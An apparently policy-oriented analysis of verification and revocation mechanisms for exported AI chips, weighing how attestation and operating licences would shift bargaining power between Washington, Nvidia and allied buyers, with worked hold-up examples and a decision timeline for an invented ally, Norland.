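Open firmware would let both governments read the code that signs the answers. Open designs already exist for a chip's root of trust (OpenTitan and Caliptra) and for an operating-system core (seL4). Nvidia's security processor is not open, and Petrie and colleagues want companies to publish such parts. Reading the code may not be enough, because a deliberate weakness can look innocent. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that designers have to justify every choice to the other side's experts.

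The governments would also have to know that the factory built what the designers published. Aarne and Petrie propose joint oversight of production and thorough testing of perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of testing at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%, so the inspectors would probably miss a small plot. No international body does this for AI chips, and setting one up would take political agreement and money.

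Accredited auditors are the most practical option for now. Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspection of data centres possible immediately, whereas on-chip location checks probably need better protection for the chip's key. An auditor approved by both governments could count the chips in a German ministry and tell BIS only whether the count was correct. Auditing is a mature profession, but the two governments would have to agree on standards for this work and on who could see the auditor's notes.

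#### Splitting the keys

If chips ever needed operating licences, several governments could share the power to issue them. Suppose there are *n* governments and a licence needs signatures from any *k* of them. A chip then stops only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 governments refuse to sign. With five governments, all five must refuse if a licence needs one signature, but any one of them can stop the chip if it needs all five. Requiring several governments to agree could therefore protect an ally if the requirement applies to stopping a chip, or expose it to five governments' vetoes instead of one if it applies to keeping the chip running.

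Aarne and Petrie describe the version in which one signature is enough to renew a chip's licence. It would suit an ally among the signers, because the ally could always keep its own chips running. Washington would still benefit, since an ally whose chips had been stolen would also want them disabled and would refuse to renew their licences. But Washington could not stop chips that the ally's government had helped to divert, so it would have to trust that government, and the arrangement would protect mainly against theft. The cryptography for requiring several signatures is well established, but there is not yet a chip that enforces the result or an agreement on who signs.

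An alternative, so far only a proposal, is for rival groups of countries to each supply a security processor for the same machine, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither side could then use a hidden backdoor alone. However, either might be able to stop the machine by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so this design is better at preventing secret access than at preventing a shutdown.

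#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues described for ARIA, a British government research agency. An AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second, openly designed processor that could monitor everything going in and out. That processor could confirm a narrow claim, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model or the data. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The part that erases them would be separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

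A flexHEG could be set up only to verify claims, or also to enforce rules. For an ally worried about revocation, the most useful feature is what its designers call a baseline ruleset, a list of work the chip will always do, even if its licence lapses. The list might include running approved models or any computation on a small enough cluster. A hospital could then keep running its diagnostic software during a dispute between governments. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might last as long as the chip.

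FlexHEGs are not close to routine use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes ranging from software alone to new hardware, and the designers expect the strongest physical security to take several years. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Nvidia's compulsory checks still rely on the company's own keys and server.

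## How would attestation change what each side can demand?

Attestation could make Washington willing to sell more chips, because buyers could prove that they hadn't passed them on. But if the same system let someone switch the chips off, buyers would be in a weaker position once they had built their data centres. The total gain might then be larger, but an ally would have less power to insist on a fair share of it. Nvidia's current checks report on chips but can't stop them, so for now allies mainly face the first effect.

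### Proof that the chips have not moved

When nobody can check chips after sale, honest buyers face restrictions meant for dishonest ones. Washington can't easily tell a Malaysian cloud company that will keep its chips from one that will resell them, so it makes both apply for a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify who has the chips after the sale, but don't provide a way to do it.

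Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that this leaves BIS with two bad choices. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says BIS can restrict exports broadly, which sends customers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. If BIS could verify chips' locations, it could approve more exports without the added smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) similarly argues that the United States needs confidence in foreign buyers before it can spread its AI technology widely.

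Kit Conklin calls this arrangement "trusted trade" in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. He notes that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and that end-use inspections have historically covered less than 1% of goods. Automatic checks would let BIS concentrate on suspicious cases and leave compliant companies alone. American firms could then sell more "without losing visibility or control over where those chips end up". Conklin is also an executive at Exiger, a supply-chain risk company that could benefit from such a programme.

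He accepts that knowing where chips are can't establish how a buyer uses them. He would add information about the buyer's owners, managers and cloud security, and suggests that a third party could monitor alongside BIS and the chip company. An ally that wanted the full benefit of trusted trade would therefore have to reveal much more than the location of its chips.

The 2025 bill made more cautious claims than its supporters did. The Senate text, published by GovInfo, said that security mechanisms "will" improve compliance and help allies guard their hardware, but only that they "may help" detect smuggling and so make larger shipments possible.

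Whether Washington would sell more also depends on why it limits sales. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) distinguishes three American strategies. Officials who favour diffusion want American technology in as many countries as possible, and verification would remove one of their main worries. Those who favour control also fear that a host government might steal AI models or seize a data centre, which a location check can't prevent. Those who favour leverage want to trade chips for concessions, such as distance from Huawei, support in UN votes or access to military bases. They would have reason to keep chips scarce even if no buyer diverted any.

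The United States appears to have used the Gulf deals more as leverage than as a way to spread its technology, since the Commerce Secretary reportedly held up chip exports to the UAE until the country had settled its investments. Attestation would remove only one of the arguments for refusing the UAE.

Voluntary proof can also become compulsory in practice. Once most buyers can show where their chips are, a buyer that refuses looks suspicious, even if it is only protecting a secret defence site. A German company that now buys chips without explaining itself might then have to explain where it keeps them.

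### Why a sale normally weakens the seller

A seller usually has the most power before the buyer has the goods. An important exception is what economists call hold-up, where one party makes an investment that is useful mainly in its dealings with the other, and the other then demands better terms. *The holdup game* (2020) quotes Victor Goldberg's 1976 description of how a supplier can do this. A firm can choose among suppliers before it decides where to build a plant, but afterwards it is partly cut off from competing suppliers, so its own supplier can demand better terms.

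*Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) explains how to measure how much of an investment is at risk. Its example is Fisher Body, which built plants to make car bodies for General Motors. The part of the investment that GM could threaten was the difference between the plants' value with GM's orders and their value without them.

The same measure works for a data centre with a hundred thousand H100s, which cost $3.4 billion at their 2022 price. An ally that owns the chips outright can keep running them after falling out with the supplier, and loses only updates, repairs and replacements. If the chips need an operating licence, the supplier can withhold it and leave them worth little more than scrap. The ally then risks losing nearly the whole $3.4 billion, along with much of the value of the building and its cooling.

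Contracts offer some protection, but Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), whose paper economists usually cite on hold-up, warned that going to court is often expensive and ineffective. Contracts also can't anticipate everything. According to Social Science Space's account of Oliver Hart's work, the parties have to bargain again when something unforeseen happens, and whoever owns the asset bargains from a stronger position. Ownership matters in Hart's theory because it normally brings control. Under an operating licence, the ally would own the chips, but someone else would decide whether they ran.

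#### The obsolescing bargain

In the 1970s, the usual worry was that the host country would change the terms after a foreign company had invested. Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A mining company can at first choose among countries, so a government offers it generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't leave without losing its investment, and the government raises taxes or takes the mine over. In 1971, Chile nationalised the copper operations of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott, which had built up allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had not, got none.

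Winter-Levy reports the fear that a Gulf government might seize an American data centre on its territory if it thought a major AI breakthrough was close, and mentions Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a parallel. Revocable chips would make seizure nearly pointless, because the machines would stop working when their licences ran out.

The reversal is greater when the ally buys the chips itself. Ordinary chips improve the ally's outside option as soon as they arrive, which weakens the supplier's bargaining position. With revocable chips, delivery strengthens the supplier's position, because the more the ally has spent, the more it stands to lose in a dispute.

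History suggests that this would strengthen an existing pattern in high technology. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. In mining and oil, host governments had tended to gain bargaining power after companies invested, but he found no such general tendency in manufacturing. Eden and colleagues explain that companies could keep their position by supplying a stream of new technology. The Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered the country, and the companies grew stronger afterwards.

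Nvidia resembles the carmakers more than the copper companies because its customers will want the next generation of chips. An ally therefore has only a temporary advantage after delivery, and revocation would remove it.

### Information and the power to cut off

Hold-up theory covers two parties, but the United States sells to dozens of countries through the same few companies. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe two advantages of such a position. A government with authority over a hub that others can't avoid can collect information that passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the strategy as using a place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

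A government needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit a hub, as Farrell and Newman show with two cases. SWIFT, based near Brussels, carries payment messages between banks around the world. The United States and its European allies together had the authority to get data from it and to have banks cut off, as they did to Iranian banks in 2012. The United States could also make American internet companies hand over data, but it had no comparable institutions for making them exclude other countries.

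Washington can currently block sales of new chips through export control law and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but it knows little about what happens to chips after delivery. Compulsory location reports would give it much of that information. Operating licences would let it cut off installed chips as well as future ones, so the United States could both monitor and cut off the same hardware.

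Attestation records would help American negotiators even if nobody switched off a chip. The records could show roughly how many chips of each generation an ally was running, and therefore how long it could manage without new ones. The negotiators would then have a good idea of the worst offer the ally would accept, while the ally would have no similar information about American stocks.

### A worked example

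These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an ally and the American side, treated as one supplier, are negotiating over chips for a data centre. The deal would be worth 100 to the two together, before subtracting an expected loss of 30 from the risk that some chips will reach China. Without a deal, the ally could get 30 by using older chips and renting, and the supplier could get 20 by selling elsewhere.

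After the expected loss, the deal leaves 70 to share, a surplus of 20 over the 50 the two sides could get separately. If they split the surplus equally, the ally gets its outside option of 30 plus 10, or 40.

| | Ordinary chips | Verified chips | Verified and revocable chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the deal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected diversion loss | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Ally's outside option | 30 | 30 | 0 |
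| Supplier's outside option | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Surplus | 20 | 42.5 | 72.5 |
| Ally gets | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 21.25 = 51.25 | 0 + 36.25 = 36.25 |
| Supplier gets | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 21.25 = 41.25 | 20 + 36.25 = 56.25 |

In the second column, verification cuts the expected loss by three-quarters and both sides gain 11.25. In the third, the chips are also revocable. After the ally has built its data centre, the supplier reopens the terms, and the ally can no longer run the chips without an agreement. The supplier does much better, and the ally ends up with less than it got from ordinary chips.

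A formula shows why. Let *G* be the gains, *L* the diversion loss, *a* the ally's outside option and *s* the supplier's:

**ally's share = *a* + (*G* − *L* − *a* − *s*) ÷ 2 = (*G* − *L* + *a* − *s*) ÷ 2**

The ally gains half a point for every point the diversion loss falls and loses half a point for every point its own outside option falls. Verification lowers the diversion loss by 22.5 points, while revocability lowers the ally's outside option by 30. The ally therefore gains overall only if its outside option falls by less than 22.5 points, so that it stays above 7.5 after the data centre is built.

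The ally might still sign. If the supplier no longer offers ordinary chips, the ally gets 36.25 with a deal and 30 without one. So if allies bought revocable chips, that would not show that the chips had made them better off.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The result depends on when the two sides bargain. An ally that foresaw the problem could ask for compensation before construction, while it still had its outside option of 30. A payment of 15, perhaps as cheaper chips or lower tariffs, would bring it back to 51.25. The ally ends up with 36.25 if it gets no such payment and the supplier reopens the terms later. Washington has changed its chip rules often enough to make such a reopening plausible.

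An ally that expected to be held up might also build less, which is the main harm from hold-up in economic theory. That would hurt the supplier too. If the gains from the deal fell below 70, the supplier would get less than the 41.25 it could get from verified chips without an off switch. Washington might therefore do better by giving up the power to revoke, if allies believed it had done so.

An outside option of zero is probably too low for most allies, because they already own chips that nobody can switch off. Even 30 may be too low for an ally that has just filled a data centre with ordinary verified chips. If those chips raised its outside option to 50, its share would be 61.25, and making the chips revocable would reduce that share by 25 points rather than 15.

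The supplier's outside option could rise or fall. If the ally has already paid for its chips, the supplier keeps the money whatever happens next, which strengthens its bargaining position. But switching off an ally's chips would frighten other customers. If that lowered the supplier's outside option from 20 to 12.5, the ally would be back at 40.

The equal split is a convention that keeps the arithmetic simple. If the ally got a quarter of the surplus, perhaps because it needed the chips urgently, switching from ordinary to revocable chips would take it from 35 to about 18. If it got more than about 57%, it would gain from the switch even with no outside option.

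The cut in diversion loss is the least certain number, because nobody knows how much smuggling location checks would deter. Finding a smuggled chip in Shenzhen also doesn't get it back, though revocation could help, since a stolen chip would eventually stop working. But even if location checks and revocation together reduced the loss to zero, an ally with no outside option would still get only 40, the same as at the start.

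Subtracting the loss from the joint total also hides who suffers it. Diversion to China mostly worries Washington, so the ally shares the benefit of reducing it only if Washington gives it something in return, such as more chips. The "supplier" is both a company that wants sales and a government that wants several other things. Nvidia might resist using an off switch against a good customer, although it would have to obey a lawful order.

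### Who would gain and who would lose?

The same formula gives different results for different buyers. The next table varies only the diversion loss that Washington expects, and verification again cuts that loss by three-quarters.

| Buyer | Expected loss before verification | Share with ordinary chips | Share with verified chips | Share if the chips are also revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted ally | 5 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 39.4 |
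| Ally in the main example | 30 | 40 | 51.25 | 36.25 |
| Partner suspected of diversion | 60 | 30 (no deal) | 47.5 | 32.5 |

#### Trusted allies

A country like Japan would gain little from proving what Washington already believes, but it would lose as much as any other country from revocability. The trusted ally in the table would come out ahead overall only if its outside option stayed above 26.25, close to the original 30.

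Japan would also lose some of its privileged position. The trusted ally gets 22.5 points more than the suspected partner with ordinary chips, but only about 7 more with verified chips. While chips are scarce, Japanese buyers could have to compete with Malaysian buyers whose chips Washington now considered nearly as safe. Japan would keep some advantage, because attestation can't show whether a government will protect AI models from spies or still be friendly in ten years.

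Allies could find attestation of individual chips less insulting than a ranking of countries. One industry source told Winter-Levy that national caps could become a "trustometer", showing each country how much Washington trusted it. Poland, for example, would probably rather have its chips checked than be placed in the second tier again.

#### Partners suspected of diversion

Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states have the most to gain from attestation. In the table, the suspected partner gets no deal if the chips are ordinary, because the expected loss outweighs the surplus. Verification makes a deal possible, and the partner gains slightly even if the chips are revocable and its outside option falls to zero. These governments may accept terms that treaty allies would refuse.

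If the Gulf states accepted revocable chips in return for quick delivery, allies that held out might have to wait longer for theirs, which could put pressure on them to accept too. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) examines a similar problem with investment treaties, which solve hold-up by limiting a host government's freedom to change the terms. It suggests that when a few poor countries sign, they can lead the rest to do the same. The first to sign draw investment away from the others, which then sign to keep up, and all may end up worse off than if none had signed.

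#### Countries with a place in the supply chain

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would keep their influence over the production of new chips, but that influence would matter less. Farrell and Newman observe that when several countries share control of a hub, they may have to cooperate to use it.

That need for cooperation gives the Dutch some say over who gets chips. But Washington could threaten to shut down chips already in Dutch data centres, and it would not need ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix to carry out the threat. Withholding the chips' operating licences would require only the keys, which an American company holds. A shutdown would also take effect much faster, since a 90-day licence would run out long before a halt in the supply of lithography machines did much harm to American AI companies.

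#### Nvidia

Nvidia would gain sales wherever verification led Washington to approve more exports. An operating licence would also give it leverage over its customers, and in principle it could charge for renewals. But Nvidia would lose some of its reputation as an ordinary commercial supplier, and its customers would have to consider American foreign policy every time they placed an order. The best outcome for Nvidia is probably the one in the second column of the worked example, which is close to the company's position of supporting location checks and opposing kill switches.

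#### China

If the checks worked, China would lose access to smuggled chips, though it might gain customers who resented the checks. The shortage of Chinese chips would keep most buyers with Nvidia for now, but a country can add a Chinese supplier while still buying from Nvidia. Malaysia is building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology, according to a news item that accompanied Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A few projects like that would help Malaysia resist an American threat, even if the Chinese system was worse.

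### Can't Washington already do this?

A sceptic could argue that revocable chips would add little, because the United States can already stop new deliveries and cut off American software. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 supports this argument. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted through a letter to the company. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the order was in force from 12 to 30 June. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days.

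Allies already depended on Washington, as the objection says, but the June order left them a fallback because they could still run downloaded models on their own chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of one such model, Kimi K3, which a Chinese company released in July 2026. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap is considerable, but Kimi K3 is still far better than nothing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, just holding it in memory would take about 35 H100s. Most allied governments could afford that many chips, and the additional ones needed to serve many users.

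Revocable chips would threaten this fallback. In the worked example, the ally keeps some outside option if it is cut off from software or new supply, but none if its chips are revoked. The difference would shrink if the ally kept enough older chips that needed no licence, but those chips wear out, and their replacements might be revocable.

Operating licences would also let Washington target one country, or one ministry, by refusing to renew the licences for its chips. The June order cut off American customers too, but with operating licences Washington could keep renewing theirs. Because carrying out such a threat would do less harm to American companies, allies would have to take it more seriously.

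*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the reversal, arguing that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the administration lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, so it may just have got what it wanted. If the hopeful reading is correct, it is another reason to think that having alternatives matters in bargaining, and allies would have few similar chips to turn to if theirs stopped working.

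### Would coercion drive buyers away?

Another objection is that Washington would never use such a power against allies, because its customers would leave. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members sell chips and cloud services, warns in Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even compulsory tracking would push core customers towards alternatives. The group has a commercial interest in saying so, but there are precedents. Farrell and Newman note that Germany developed wireless in response to Britain's dominance of the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War. Winter-Levy says that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries to grow. Within days of the June cut-off, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*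 that other countries were looking for AI they could control.

The worked example gives a rough idea of when the threat of leaving would restrain Washington. The supplier gains 15 by exploiting revocability once. If the ally then buys elsewhere, the supplier loses 21.25 on the next deal, the difference between the 41.25 it would have got from verified chips and its outside option of 20. One lost deal would outweigh the gain from coercion, so a patient supplier should hold back.

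That depends on the ally having an alternative supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a chokepoint's power comes from switching costs and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as market share. An ally that replaced its chips might also have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. Adding a second chip designer would help little if both used the same factory and memory supplier. The threat would also be weak while chips were scarce, because the supplier could quickly find another buyer and would lose much less than 21.25.

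Over ten years the threat looks more serious. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are unlikely to remain a chokepoint, since developers keep getting more out of less computing power, and that American unpredictability already gives allies good reason to spread their infrastructure among like-minded countries. Farrell and Newman think American network power would most likely end if allies left because they felt Washington was abusing it, since those allies control important hubs or could build alternatives. This applies well to chips, because a group including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have much of what it needed to make its own.

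Fear of losing customers would therefore restrain an administration that cared about the next decade more than it would restrain one in the middle of a crisis. It would do little to prevent milder pressure. Delaying a renewal, or hinting at a delay during tariff talks, might win a concession without persuading any government to spend billions on a different supplier.

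## What must allied governments decide before verification becomes normal practice?

Allied governments have about a year to influence how American companies and officials will check exported chips. Comments on the November 2026 rule close on 19 January 2027. If the president signs the Chip Security Act on 31 December with the June amendment's timetable, the Commerce Department will have to name its preferred checks by late July 2027 and require them by the end of that year. Negotiators may have changed those dates. Congress could still drop the Act, but Nvidia's own requirement for foreign neoclouds would remain.

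The table puts eight decisions in the order they fall due, using those assumed dates.

| Decision | Latest useful date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| What to write into purchase contracts | Before the next order | The buyer commits its money |
| Whether to bargain alone or together | 19 January 2027 | Comments on the November rule close |
| Whether to accept checks, seek an exemption or trade checks for supply | Spring 2027 | The Commerce Department is drafting its report to Congress |
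| Whether to adopt national rules on resale | Spring 2027 | A new law needs most of a year to take effect |
| Whether to exempt defence sites | Late July 2027 | The department reports which checks it plans to require |
| Who runs the verifier | Late September 2027 | The department proposes its rule |
| What data may leave the country | Autumn 2027 | The public comments on the proposed rule |
| What follows a failed check | End of 2027 | The final rule appears |

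Norland, an invented country used here to compare the choices, is a mid-sized treaty ally with no important chip company. It plans to buy 50,000 Nvidia B200s for one site: 40,000 for hospitals, ministries, universities and paying companies, and 10,000 for its defence ministry. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips cost $2 billion. The first 20,000 arrive in autumn 2027 and the rest in 2028. The order totals about 1.8 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a second-tier country over three years. Under the current rules, Norland needs no licence.

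### What allied governments have said so far

Allies have argued openly about American controls on chipmaking equipment but said very little about checks on chips. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays POLITICO's reporting that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said afterwards that "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The Dutch government had argued in June that its export controls were a matter of national sovereignty. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU shares the American security goal but warned against coercing European equipment makers.

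The same principle could apply to American checks inside a Dutch data centre. As far as is publicly known, neither the EU nor the Netherlands has made that argument. The EU's 2025 promise to adopt security requirements in line with American ones suggests that it is unlikely to do so.

No British, Japanese or South Korean position on verification has been prominent in the debate over the Act. All three governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes a working group on technology security, so they may be discussing the subject in private. The nearest British signal concerns purchasing. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions reports that Andy Burnham, then the prime minister-in-waiting, would push a "buy British" policy for cloud and AI services. It is unclear whether any ally has commented on the November rule.

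In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht complains that most middle powers barely reacted to the Diffusion Rule because they underestimated how much they would need chips. He contrasts them with the UAE, which knew it had money and energy to offer and negotiated for chips. He overstates how little they reacted, since the European Commission objected on the day the rule appeared. But the Commission asked for unrestricted access in general, while the UAE bargained over a particular project. Allies now risk being as vague about verification as the Commission was about access.

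### What to write into purchase contracts

The contract comes first because an ally has most of its bargaining power before it signs, and it can negotiate without waiting for Congress.

Signing the seller's standard contract is quickest, and while chips are scarce, a buyer that insists on special terms could lose its place in the queue. But some useful terms would cost Nvidia little. The company already says its chips have no kill switch, so it should be able to promise in writing that it won't add one in an update. Norland could also ask for:

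- the right to refuse firmware updates that would restrict how the chips run
- the reference values and certificates it would need to check the chips itself
- a list of everything the monitoring software sends abroad, and notice before that list changes
- payment on delivery, with a refund of any deposit if new American rules block a shipment
- enough spare chips to last until it replaces the system.

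At the failure rate from the American supercomputing centre, Norland would need about 225 replacements a year, or 900 over four years. Buying that many spares as insurance would cost $36 million, less than 2% of the order. Paying on delivery would protect the $1.2 billion that Norland plans to spend on the 2028 batch.

A contract can't override a US government order, but it can specify who bears the loss. It also gives the buyer a legal claim if Nvidia restricts the chips without such an order. Governments rarely publish these contracts, so it is hard to know whether any ally has obtained similar terms.

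Norland's choice of operator could also affect whether it has to use Fleet Intelligence. If a private company runs the site and rents out computing power, Nvidia may treat the company as a neocloud and require Fleet Intelligence even if Congress drops the Act. A ministry that ran the chips only for public services might avoid the requirement. Norland should ask Nvidia to confirm in writing whether the requirement would apply before it appoints an operator.

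### Whether to bargain alone or together

The first joint test is the comment period on the November rule. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres as the main subjects for comments. Norland would cross that threshold if its site provided Chinese-owned companies with the computing power of about 333 B200s, only 0.7% of the planned chips, so a few commercial customers could be enough. Norland might ask BIS to exempt sites that provide only a small share of their capacity to Chinese-owned companies.

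Writing a comment takes a few weeks of officials' time. BIS can ignore it, and the rule is already in force, but a comment could influence more than one rule. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December defence bill would require the Commerce Department to issue a licence requirement for remote access. If the department has to rewrite its rule, it will probably start with the objections it already has on file.

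An ally that bargains alone can move faster and ask for exactly what it needs. But Norland's order is small, at a tenth of the number of chips the UAE could reportedly import each year. Five allies with orders that size would together buy 250,000 chips, about as many as Nvidia plans to supply to South Korea. Even then, they would have limited bargaining power during a shortage, because Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could also use its cooperation on chipmaking equipment and memory as a bargaining point.

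Groups take time to agree, and one member may accept worse terms in return for faster delivery. The European campaign against the MATCH Act is only mildly encouraging. Eight days after the ministers met, the defence bill still contained the Act, in a version McGuire considered softer than the original. European objections may have helped soften it, but Congress also had other reasons to change it. If allies wait until one country has signed a verification deal, Washington will probably offer the rest the same terms.

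#### Proposals for a secure chips agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious arrangement, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. Members would first give every chip a unique identity and register it, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Eventually the agreement would help the agency monitor whether countries were following its safety rules.

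An ally might prefer this to the current system because its access would depend on published conditions and an international body's judgement. Its access now depends heavily on the US Commerce Secretary. But that body does not exist, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The United States would also have to give up some discretion, which it has little reason to do while it can set the terms alone. Unless the agreement also obliged suppliers to sell to certified members, Norland could meet every condition and still receive no chips.

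The plan also ties chip access to the regulation of very large training runs, although many allied buyers only want to run finished models. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training let developers manage without huge clusters.

Allies could start with the registry and the audits, which don't require a new agency or new hardware. Each government would keep its own register in a common format, and members would accept one another's auditors. The working group on technology security might be a good place to negotiate this, although no EU country has signed the declaration that proposed the group. A group without the United States would be easier to form but might annoy Washington. Its audits would help with chip access only if the US Commerce Department accepted them.

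### Whether to accept the checks, seek an exemption or trade them for supply

The simplest course for an ally is to accept American checks as they are introduced. This avoids delays and may improve the ally's reputation, but it gives Washington something valuable without getting a concession in return.

An exemption would keep foreign monitoring out of Norland's data centres, but the June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives does not offer allies one. Norland could instead ask the Secretary for the lightest version of the checks, perhaps a yearly inventory by an approved auditor. U.S. officials might then suspect that Norland was hiding something, especially if its neighbours had accepted stricter checks.

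The third option is to offer verification in return for guaranteed supply. Norland already buys without a licence, so the guarantee would have to cover future restrictions. Norland could ask Washington for a written commitment not to impose a new licence requirement on the 2028 batch if the first batch passes its checks. It could also ask for twelve months' notice of any change and a continued supply of spare parts during a dispute. This protection would be valuable because, under the version of the early 2026 draft that Reuters saw, an order of 50,000 chips would have needed assurances from Norland's government.

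A promise from the current administration would not bind Congress or the next president. Norland should insist that the supply commitment start on the same day as the checks, so that it does not, like the EU, have to act first.

Norland can get the most in return for agreeing to verification while it is still voluntary. Once the final rule is in force, every buyer will have to comply, and Norland will have only extras to offer, such as stricter resale laws or more frequent inspections. The July report is also the natural place for a concession, because it must include any recommendations for relaxing controls on countries that receive verified chips. An offer made in August will probably be too late for that report.

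### Whether to adopt national rules against diversion

An ally can leave diversion to US law or make it an offence under its own law. National rules might require a permit to export advanced chips and require dealers to report large domestic resales. They could also require data centres to record who ultimately owns their customers.

National rules can replace American ones, as the Dutch controls on older ASML machines did in 2024. Its own rules would also give Norland's officials the legal power to inspect data centres and punish smugglers without relying on a foreign agency's findings.

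In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips, and sixteen months later the United States imposed a licence requirement on the country anyway. American officials may have doubted that Malaysia would enforce its rule, or wanted their own control regardless. Either way, a country that passes a law without getting a commitment in return can't count on better treatment.

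The EU already controls exports of many sensitive goods and in 2025 added some advanced computing chips to its list. In the dispute over chipmaking equipment, Šefčovič defended the bloc's controls as "effective" and said there is "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). To make the same case for AI chips, the EU would need records of where they went after import. That is difficult in a single market, where a German company can generally resell a server in Poland without an export permit.

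Norland would have to pay for licensing staff and inspectors, and honest dealers would face more paperwork. It could reduce the burden by requiring reports only for sales of, say, 100 chips or more, although smugglers could then split their purchases to stay under the limit. If Norland waits for the final US rule before drafting a law, US officials and Nvidia may be the only ones enforcing the checks throughout 2028.

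### Whether to exempt defence sites

A full exemption would protect Norland's military secrets best, but Washington would reasonably object. If nobody could count the 10,000 chips in the defence hall, a corrupt official could sell civilian chips and claim they had been moved there.

Remote reporting would answer that objection but could expose the site's size and activity. A sensible compromise is to have an auditor with a security clearance inspect the site and to send only the result abroad. How well the inspection works depends on how many chips are missing. If 100 of the 10,000 were missing, a random check of 300 would probably expose the theft. If only ten were missing, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 for a 95% chance of detecting it.

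The EU's closest position to one on chip verification concerns cloud services. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reports that the proposed law places defence in its most critical tier. This suggests the Commission would resist outside monitoring of military computing, but the proposal does not cover American checks on chips.

Norland can also time its deliveries. If the defence ministry receives its 10,000 chips in autumn 2027, before the rule takes effect, the chips should not need a security mechanism while they stay there. But the Secretary might still claim the power to check on them, and later replacements would need a mechanism. Norland would also have to order the chips soon, before it knew what the checks would involve.

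At a mixed site, records of the civilian chips could reveal something about the military ones if the two share a network or a maintenance team. Norland should separate the two halls' networks and registers when it builds the halls. Separating them later would cost more and might mean shutting down some machines.

### Who should run the verifier

Nvidia's verifier is free, and the US government is likely to trust its results, but using it leaves the records with an American company. A national verifier would keep the records in the allied country, though the Commerce Department might reject its results.

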